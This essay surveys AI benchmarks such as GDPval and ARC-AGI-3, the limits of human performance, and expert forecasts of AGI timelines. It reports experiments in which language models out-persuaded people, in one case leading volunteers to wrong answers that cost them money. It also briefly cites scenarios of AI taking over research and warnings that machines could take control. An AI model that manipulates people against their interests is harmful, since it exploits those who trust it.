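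Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* covered the contest in November under a headline about "AI’s current limits". The AI-assisted searches all used the technique Elkies pioneered in 2006, but made it much faster, raising the record by three in two months after it had risen by one in 18 years. Mathematicians hadn't found a better technique in those years either, so the contest is poor evidence that people are more original than machines. Breaking more records also can't show that ranks have no limit. That would take a proof, which neither people nor machines have found.

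### Why three tests give such different scores

Three well-known tests of AI seem to contradict one another. GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, suggests models are close to or ahead of professionals. The Remote Labor Index suggests they fail at most paid work. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar computer games, suggested at its launch that they could hardly learn anything new.

| Test | The work | What counts as success | Scores of the best models |
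|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Reports, spreadsheets and similar work from 44 occupations | A professional rates the model's work as equal to an expert's or better | 48% in September 2025, 71% that December |
| Remote Labor Index | Whole freelance projects, such as a building design or an animation | A reasonable client would accept the result | 2.5% in October 2025, 16.1% in July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Games without instructions | Finishing each level in as few moves as a person | Below 1% in March 2026 |

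GDPval gives the model a clear request and the files it needs. The result is usually a document, the kind of work language models produce best. Graders compare it with an expert's work without knowing which is which, so a model can win with a better-organized report even if it would be a poor employee.

Projects in the Remote Labor Index took freelancers nearly 29 hours on average, and many involve video, sound or three-dimensional models. One missing or damaged file can ruin an otherwise good project. The human standard is also high, because a freelancer had already completed each project successfully, though no single freelancer could do them all. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, gives the July scores as 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1 per cent for Fable 5. The best score had risen more than sixfold in nine months, but Fable 5 still failed about five projects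 in six.

In ARC-AGI-3's games, the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People could solve all the games. A model's score on a level is the number of moves a person needed divided by the number the model used, squared. A model that takes ten times as many moves as a person to finish a level gets (1/10)², or 1 per cent. A model that learns a game slowly can therefore score near zero.

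A score also depends on the harness, the software that shows the model the game and carries out its moves. High Learning Rate's *Research Agents Miss the Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6's scores on ARC-AGI-3 by fixing the harness. Part of the apparent gap between the model and people therefore came from the harness.

High Learning Rate also describes a test of reliability, APEX-Accounting, which has 160 tasks written by experts. No agent passed more than 2.6 per cent of the tasks on all eight attempts. An agent could score this low and still succeed on most attempts, since one with a 63 per cent chance of success each time would pass all eight only about 2.5 per cent of the time (0.63⁸). Accountants make mistakes too, but a client who has to check every set of accounts gains little from an agent that is usually right.

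People get better at a job by doing it, and models are still weak at this. Epoch AI tests it with EBR-bench, in which a model plays a complex board game repeatedly and has the chance to learn from its earlier attempts. *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reports results that suggest models struggle to learn this way. This may be one reason why a model that can write an excellent report on request can still be a poor colleague.

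### The horse that could do sums

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that researchers still lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition. In an interview introduced in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she calls AI an "alien intelligence" because it doesn't work the way human minds do. She wants AI researchers to borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals.

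One of her cautionary tales is about Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans got the answer right only if the questioner knew it. The horse was watching for tiny movements that people made unintentionally when he reached the right number.

A language model may score well on a test because it saw similar questions in training or picked up on patterns in how people write tests. Even without these shortcuts, a high score can overstate a model's abilities. Someone who passes a law exam can usually also follow a client's story and notice what is missing from it, but a model that passes may not be able to.

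The best reply to Mitchell is that AI has also succeeded outside benchmarks, by making real discoveries. AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) points out that such problems are puzzles with known answers. The unit distance conjecture had no known answer, so the OpenAI model that disproved it couldn't have been responding to a questioner who knew the result, whereas Hans failed without one.

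This reply works for the discovery itself, whether or not the model reasons as a person would. But a discovery doesn't show how often the model fails or what else it can do. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others the day after it released its hundreds of mathematical results in October, The Rundown AI reports. Mitchell's warning is most useful when someone uses success at one kind of task to predict success at another. It also applies to failures, as the faulty harness showed.

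### Is any of these gaps permanent?

These results don't show that any gap is permanent. A theorem that applied to machines but not to people would show that, and a score that stayed flat for years while models improved at everything else would at least suggest it. None of the tests relies on such a theorem, and scores have risen quickly wherever researchers have repeated a measurement. Epoch's test of invention and the test by Kirgis and colleagues are too new to show a trend, but Owen and Bye think recent models do far better on Epoch's test than models from a year earlier would have.

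Rising scores don't guarantee that machines will catch up soon. Models probably complete the easiest freelance projects first, so going from 16 to 90 per cent may be much harder than going from 2.5 to 16. OpenAI's researchers have presumably also given agents the jobs that suit agents best.

Research judgement may be the hardest gap to close with current training methods, because reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good work from bad. In an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, an AI reviewer noticed many of the same faults in two papers as human experts did, although it gave serious and minor faults similar weight. If AI reviewers can judge research reliably, developers could use their verdicts as rewards. But both papers were bad, so the experiment didn't test whether the reviewer could recognise good research.

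## Are there tasks at which nobody can do much better?

At some tasks, people may already be close to the task ceiling, the best result that any person or machine could reach. If so, machines can't do much better than people at those tasks.

Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, proved that perfect play by both sides in checkers (draughts) leads to a draw, so no player can do better than draw against a perfect opponent. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, and their computers had been working on it, with one long break, since 1989. The computers started from the end of the game, where one piece is left and the winner is obvious, and worked backwards through every position with two pieces, then three, and so on up to ten, which gave the correct result for 39 trillion positions. Other programs then searched forward from the opening until they reached positions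 with known results. They could skip most positions, because proving that a player can draw requires only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves.

Chinook's developers found a checkers strategy that even a superintelligence couldn't beat. The best human player, long-time world champion Marion Tinsley, had come close to that standard, losing only three games between 1950 and 1991. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any living player, but it could win only if its opponent made a mistake.

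Nobody has solved chess, so nobody knows exactly how far people are from perfect play, but handicap games give some indication. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), a computer that had just overtaken the world champion in the late 1990s would have lost its advantage by giving up one pawn. Today's programs can give up the equivalent of 2.4 pawns. The best human players had been well short of perfect play, and nobody could have measured the gap by comparing them with one another.

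### When chance sets the ceiling

Chance also limits what anyone can achieve. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent probability and nobody can find out anything more about it. Forecasters often measure their accuracy by the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Someone who says 70 per cent can expect a score of

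0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

For someone who says 60 per cent, it is

0.7 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.112 + 0.108 = 0.22.

No forecast has a better expected score than 0.21. Being off by ten percentage points worsens the expected score by only 0.01, and luck on a single question affects the score far more. It would take several hundred questions like this one to tell the two forecasters apart with any confidence.

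However, this limit depends on what forecasters can find out. Suppose better research would show that half of these "70 per cent" events have a 90 per cent chance and the other half 50 per cent. The best expected scores are then 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.17. A machine that reads more than anyone else could therefore improve on what had looked like the best possible score.

### Predicting people's lives

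The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues used the Fragile Families Challenge to test how well researchers could predict life outcomes, and published the results in 2020. The 160 teams had data on more than 4,200 American families, from a child's birth to age nine, and had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for losing a job, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). The best entries only modestly outperformed a simple formula with four variables.

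Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds…*, tested whether the challenge's six outcomes were unusually hard to predict. They used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. Most outcomes were hard to predict, and even on the easiest ones the complex methods usually did little better than a simple one. But the study used only standard methods and about 2,100 families, so the predictions may have been poor because of the data rather than because life outcomes are inherently unpredictable.

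In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026), Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues tried to measure how much of the difficulty is due to chance. In their contest, 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents would have a child between 2021 and 2023. The best model, which used survey data, identified 66 per cent of the people who had a child, and 91 per cent of those it picked did have one. Its F1 score, an average weighted towards the lower of those two figures, was 0.76.

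Sivak and colleagues estimated the ceiling by simulating a population in which births depended only on age, partnership, intentions and biological luck, such as how long a couple takes to conceive. A model given data on everything except the luck would score between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. The best real model scored well below that range, though other kinds of luck, such as whom someone meets, could make the true ceiling lower.

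Better information improved predictions more than bigger data sets or newer methods did. The contest's other models were trained on official records of about four million people, and a language model did no better with these records than older techniques. When Sivak and colleagues tested the survey model and the records-based models on the same people, the survey model predicted more accurately, probably because the survey had asked people whether they wanted children.

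### Are human forecasters near the limit?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think that machines have little room to beat people at most tasks. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on their work, Narayanan says that people are limited in chess by how much they can compute, but that most tasks aren't like chess. He says the limit in medical research is how much anyone knows, and in writing it is the nature of the task.

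In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. They predicted that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams with simple software. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They think human performance at both tasks is "essentially near" the limit of what is possible.

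ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, put the superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* and projected that AI would catch up around November 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026, earlier than projected, that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

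The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. *The copier line* notes that the superforecasters' score on questions from prediction markets is based on only 57 questions, far too few to detect a small difference in skill. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams, and that AI systems may just be copying market prices. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but these objections are reasonable.

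A contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus avoids several of these problems. A team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions in the same season, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. In the table, a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
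| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer result, which Wilson (2026) published on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, is far too close to show that either team was better. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, because the bots have matched people but not outperformed them. If people are already near the best possible score, the bots' scores should now level off. The improvement between spring and summer was too small to show whether that is happening.

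Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, gives some evidence that forecasting accuracy has a low ceiling. In the study, markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3 per cent on American football and 6 per cent on film takings. Scott Alexander replies on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that sport is a poor guide to politics because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. He thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters.

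He also makes rough guesses at how much forecasts could still improve. Suppose a prediction market gives an event a 50 per cent chance, and the event then happens. He estimates that the best possible AI would on average have given it between 54 and 62 per cent, which is a real advantage but far from certainty.

The AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid progress in AI, accepts that some error is unavoidable but sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* points out that the best human forecasting has repeatedly improved. Someone writing in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. Researchers then found superforecasters, who did better individually, and later learned to combine them into teams that did better still. This history makes it unlikely that the best human teams of 2026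 are exactly at the limit, but it doesn't show that the remaining gap is large.

### Can a machine be more persuasive?

The prediction about persuasion already looks weaker. In an experiment that Francesco Salvi and colleagues published in 2025, 900 people debated online with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leanings, it was more persuasive than a human debater 64 per cent of the time, excluding ties. Without those facts, it was about as persuasive as people were.

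Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues tested persuasion that year when people had money at stake, in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. Volunteers took a quiz that paid them for right answers, while either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into a particular answer. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. Claude persuaded more people than they did, even when its answer was wrong and following it cost the volunteers money.

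Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about trained people, so neither experiment refutes them. The human persuaders weren't experienced barristers or sales staff, and changing someone's mind about a quiz question is easier than changing it about their savings. But the models in both experiments are now well out of date, and they already did better than ordinary people with a reason to try.

Narayanan told EFF, a digital-rights group, that no "magic piece of text" will persuade people of something they never wanted to believe. He is probably right, but a machine could still be more persuasive than a human. If a good salesperson persuades 10 per cent of customers and a machine persuades 12 per cent, the machine is better, even though it fails to persuade most of them.

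### Does knowledge get harder to win?

Narayanan also said in that interview that doctors are limited by how little medical research has discovered, not by how fast they think. That limit is real for a doctor treating a patient today, but research can raise it. Much of research is intellectual work, so the question becomes whether machines can do that work better than people.

In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, the columnist Gautam Mukunda (2026) doubts that greater intelligence will keep producing gains. He argues that people use intelligence first where feedback is fast and clear, so the remaining problems are those where it helps least. "The more you know, the harder it becomes to learn even more," he writes. He cites the physicist Paul Dirac, who said in 1975 that second-rate physicists had once found it easy to do first-rate work, while first-rate physicists now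 struggled to do second-rate work. Economists have found a similar pattern in computer chips, where doubling the density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

The mathematical discoveries of 2026 show that machines can solve problems that are very hard for people. Mukunda himself mentions the Navier–Stokes problem, which mathematicians had failed to solve since the 1930s, until AI solved it. But he also lists mathematics among the fields with fast feedback and clear right answers, so he can accept all these discoveries without giving up his argument.

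Mukunda's better example is cancer, because a new treatment needs experiments on living bodies, which take years to respond. But he grants that intelligence might improve the "hit rate". That could be enough for AI to outperform people. Suppose a trial takes five years, and one in ten of the drugs that human researchers choose works. If one in five of a machine's choices works, each trial still takes five years, but the machine finds twice as many treatments from the same number of trials.

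Diminishing returns slow people down too. If the next discovery in physics takes ten times as much work as the last, universities and data centres both face that increase, but a data centre can add workers faster. Mukunda's argument is good against forecasts that AI will soon cure every disease, but weak against the claim that machines will do research better than people.

### Better by whose standard?

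All these comparisons need a score, and some tasks don't have one that everybody accepts. Narayanan told EFF that it isn't even clear what being a better writer means.

In a 2024 study, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked non-experts to rate poems by ChatGPT and by famous poets, including Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson. The readers rated ChatGPT's poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suggested this was partly because the AI's poems were easier to understand.

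If the best poem is the one that most people enjoy, a machine had outperformed Shakespeare by 2024. Many critics would say that a poem can be worth more because it is difficult, and that the readers who preferred the machine's poems chose badly. More data wouldn't settle this, because the two sides disagree about what poems are for.

This doesn't make every judgement of writing arbitrary. Almost everyone agrees that a detective story is worse if the murderer has to be in two places at once, and a machine could be better than any human editor at catching such mistakes. It could also learn to predict which of two novels a particular reader will prefer, which is a question with a right answer.

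Decisions about values have the same mixture. Suppose a town council must decide whether to cut down a wood to build a bypass. A machine might forecast the traffic, the cost and the effect on birds better than any planner. But if one councillor cares more about the wood and another about a shorter drive to work, they can accept every forecast and still disagree about whether the machine made the right choice.

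## How far do experts disagree today, and about what?

Experts disagree about whether human-level AI is already here, will come later, or will never come. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig thought in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, while in September 2026 Ken Archer, a product leader at Microsoft, put the chance that it ever will at zero. Most surveyed researchers and forecasters expect it eventually but disagree by decades about when. Much of the spread comes from how the question is worded and who is asked.

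### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal the year before (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. They told both groups to consider only what would be feasible, not whether anyone would use the machines.

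Each person gave three estimates, such as the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's estimates and averaged the curves.

| Machines do better than people at | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

The 50 per cent dates are 69 years apart, which makes little sense. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should also beat them at every job. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the 2017 paper on the first survey in the series, also reported a much later date for full automation of labour than for machines that beat people at every task.

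Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest several possibilities. People in the occupations group first had to give dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and to name a job that machines would take over last. Thinking about a surgeon's job may make automation seem harder than thinking about "every task". Some respondents may also have considered physical work only when the question was about jobs. If so, 2047 is closer to a forecast for intellectual tasks alone.

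A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. When Grace and colleagues named a probability and asked for the year, respondents gave the "every task" milestone even odds of arriving within 17 years. That rose to 34 years when the question named a year and asked for the probability. The published date of 2047 combines the two sets of answers.

### Will today's methods be enough?

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a society of AI researchers, surveyed its community about methods instead of dates. About a fifth of the 475 respondents were students, and two-thirds worked or studied mainly at universities (AAAI, 2025). Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling up large language models was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI.

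That report is wrong on one point and probably on another. The question was about scaling up "current AI approaches", not only language models. Respondents also chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, and only 36 per cent those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If half answered the questions on AGI, the 76 per cent would be about 180 people.

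Of the respondents who answered on reasoning, 62 per cent estimated that symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and symbols, would have to make up at least half of any system that reasons as well as people. The mathematical results of 2026 only partly support this view. Language models found the proofs, but Lean, a symbolic program, checked several of the most important ones.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites a smaller survey from 2024, in which 63 per cent of AI researchers expected AGI within 20 years. Someone could doubt current methods and still expect AGI fairly soon if they thought a new method would arrive in time. Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, for example, criticize language models but expect machines to surpass people.

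### 2050, if it happens this century

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. It asked them about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026, before most of that year's mathematical discoveries. Its definition, given in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), has two parts:

- The system must be able to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
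- Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent probability that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

Without that assumption, the overall probability reaches 50 per cent later, in about 2057. An overall probability of 50 per cent corresponds to 62.5 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.8) on the experts' conditional forecast, which is halfway between the forecast's 50 per cent for 2050 and 75 per cent for 2065. The date is approximate because the medians may come from different people.

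The panel was asked when more than half of its members would agree that AGI exists, so strictly speaking it was forecasting its own opinion. If the panellists are slow to recognize AGI, the date they forecast will be later than its actual arrival.

An earlier question had a worse problem, which a critic pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). The institute had asked what share of the panel would choose each of several descriptions of AI in 2030, then reported the answers as probabilities. On average, experts expected 23 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" progress. But someone sure that 23 per cent will choose it is sure that most will not, so the answer doesn't mean a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. The institute later corrected its report.

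### Who answers the survey

People who work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) tend to expect it sooner. Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), 72 of their 170 respondents had attended a conference on AGI, and only 29 were among the most-cited AI researchers. The AGI group was also the most likely to reply.

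*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) measured the effect by surveying people at three conferences in 2018. Those at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than the others and were more certain of them. The last few tasks also made a large difference to the forecasts. Respondents gave even odds that AI could automate 90 per cent of paid human tasks within 25 years, but the same odds for 99 per cent only within 50 years.

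Volunteers who take the AI Futures Project's yearly forecasting survey give even earlier dates. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their median date for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task was 2030.

| Who answered | Milestone | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| People at AI conferences, 2018 | 90% of paid human tasks | 2043 |
| The same people | 99% of paid human tasks | 2068 |
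| Published AI researchers, 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | 90% of tasks in every non-physical job | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project's volunteers | Every cognitive task | 2030 |

Grace and colleagues tried to limit this kind of bias by describing their survey only vaguely in the invitations. Only 15 per cent of those contacted replied, but the researchers found no sign that the low response rate had changed the results much. Respondents' backgrounds mattered more, as those who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines to beat people at every task 11 years sooner than the rest did.

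### Most forecasts were too slow

Researchers' forecasts about mathematics have already proved badly wrong. In the 2023 survey, they expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Clay Institute's Millennium Prize problems. Asked to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in the "computer and mathematical" category.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median forecast for when AI would solve a problem like the Navier–Stokes problem was about 2054. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026.

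Benjamin Todd compared many forecasts of AI progress with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, but what they expected in six months usually happened within 6 to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts were mostly too slow. He had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent in September.

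This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of late dates for tasks with checkable answers, but a weaker one for everything else. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

Accurate short-term forecasts also don't show who is right about AGI. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The two groups could agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI would follow.

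### An intelligence explosion in 2027?

Daniel Kokotajlo is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve themselves. In August 2026 he gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. Once one exists, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI.

He and his colleagues moved their forecasts forward in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that such a system will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

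Their main reason was an estimate by METR that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI itself had caused most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's help alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. But METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the overall figure were anything from 1.3 to 3, which is a wide range to base such a precise date on. Three months earlier, the probability of this speed-up in the forecasters' own model was below 4 per cent, even in Kokotajlo's version.

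Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued for dates several decades away. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025, he and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu said that AI research also needs computing power for experiments, so adding more or faster researchers can't speed it up indefinitely.

Suppose a project spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, the project takes 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of the original time, so it goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant thinking would only double the speed. A 1.7-fold overall gain requires thinking almost six times as fast, so Kokotajlo's side can say that such a gain is already impressive, and Erdil's side can say that little more is possible. The main uncertainty is whether AI can also reduce the waiting, for example by choosing better experiments or making them cheaper.

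AI researchers take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously. Many of those interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) discussed one as a natural result of automating AI research, though they differed widely on when it would come and how fast. Grace and colleagues' respondents were more doubtful. Even assuming that machines could already do every task better than people, the median respondent gave only about even odds that the argument for an explosion was broadly correct.

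People inside AI companies often expect very capable systems soon. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI progress. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, wrote that the leading companies were "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Employees have a financial interest in believing this, but the signatories were asking for ways to slow their own industry.

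### Do they mean the same thing by AGI?

Some forecasts would be hard to score even after the date has passed. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Can the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), objects that the report does not define AGI. Benaich scores his own predictions each year, and counted two of the previous ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. Without a definition, he could easily count the AGI prediction as partly correct too.

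*Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) leaves AGI undefined because its meaning is so contested, and recommends that researchers choose more specific goals.

Different definitions can't explain every gap between forecasts. Lifland and colleagues require AI to beat top experts at virtually all tasks, a higher standard than the Forecasting Research Institute's 90th percentile. If both groups expected AI to improve at the same rate, Lifland and colleagues would give a later date than the institute's panel. Their date is much earlier, so the two groups disagree about how fast AI will improve.

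### What the authors of the 2014 article have said since

Hawking died in 2018. Of the other three, Wilczek has been the most cautious about dates. In 2019 he thought machines were decades, if not centuries, from overtaking people. Seven years is too short to refute that, but machines running on the kind of chips he considered inadequate have since outdone the best mathematicians.

Tegmark has helped to measure how far machines still have to go, as a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*.

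Russell is concerned about what happens if machines do overtake people. He and Vincent Conitzer chaired the AAAI report's chapter on ethics and safety, which says that some ideas about AI that used to be futuristic no longer are. The chapter quotes Turing's 1951 warning that "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and describes today's methods for making AI do what people want as extremely brittle.

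The 2014 article said that hardly anyone was doing serious research on the risks. That is no longer true. The first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI drew 700 people in February 2025. Concern has also spread. In a survey reported by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

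### Who thinks it is impossible?

| Subject of the disagreement | One view | An opposing view |
|---|---|---|
| When | Kokotajlo: AI will probably surpass human AI researchers in 2027 | Erdil: AGI is decades away |
| Method | Norvig: developers can improve current methods | Most AAAI respondents: scaling up current methods is unlikely to be enough |
| What counts | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: the best models of 2023 were already AGI | Forecasting Research Institute: AGI must beat most professionals in every non-physical job |
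| Whether it is possible | Hawking and his co-authors: no law of physics prevents it | Landgrebe and Smith: mathematics prevents it |

Very few experts think it is impossible for AI to outperform humans at every intellectual task. Archer, who is one of them, said at a Harvard panel in September 2026 that he was "p-zero on artificial general intelligence", meaning he gave it a probability of zero. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic and Microsoft Researchers Weigh Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he thought forecasts of superintelligence showed ignorance of how science progresses. He compared them to the belief of several physicists in the 1700s that their field was nearly finished.

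The comparison is a fair warning to anyone who thinks only a few problems remain. But those physicists were wrong because much was left to discover, and their successors went on to discover a great deal of it. This history suggests that AGI may take longer than people expect, not that it will never come. A probability of exactly zero is a very strong claim, because no evidence can change it. Under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds, and zero times any number is zero.

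Jackson Kernion, who leads Anthropic's human feedback programme, told the same panel that models differ from people in experience rather than ability. He said they lack the "continuity of experience" that people bring to every conversation. That resembles Sutton's complaint that language models don't learn on the job, which is a limit of the method used to build them.

The philosopher Dan Williams defends a more moderate scepticism in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). The "crazy AI people", a term he uses affectionately, expect AI to automate AI research within a few years, quickly become superintelligent and then transform the world. Williams doubts this, partly because such dramatic predictions rarely come true. But he thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that these changes will be slower, smaller or more uneven than they expect. In his view, a responsible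 sceptic doesn't assume that human abilities have a mysterious basis that machines could never reproduce.

Williams counts Steven Pinker and Arvind Narayanan among the responsible sceptics, but he admits that sceptics have been badly wrong about mathematics. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It reached that standard in July 2025.

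Surveys can hide people who think a milestone will never arrive. Some respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey wrote "never" or "infinity" instead of a date. The researchers replaced those answers with 100 million years to include them in the average. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 20 per cent chance that AGI won't arrive this century, but the reason could be a war, a ban or slow progress as well as a fundamental limit.

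The most serious case for a fundamental limit comes from people who offer a specific argument, such as Roger Penrose, Jobst Landgrebe, Barry Smith and Iris van Rooij. They are outnumbered, but a valid proof would outweigh the opinions of 2,778 researchers, so their critics have to find the step that fails, as Michael Guerzhoy did with van Rooij's proof.
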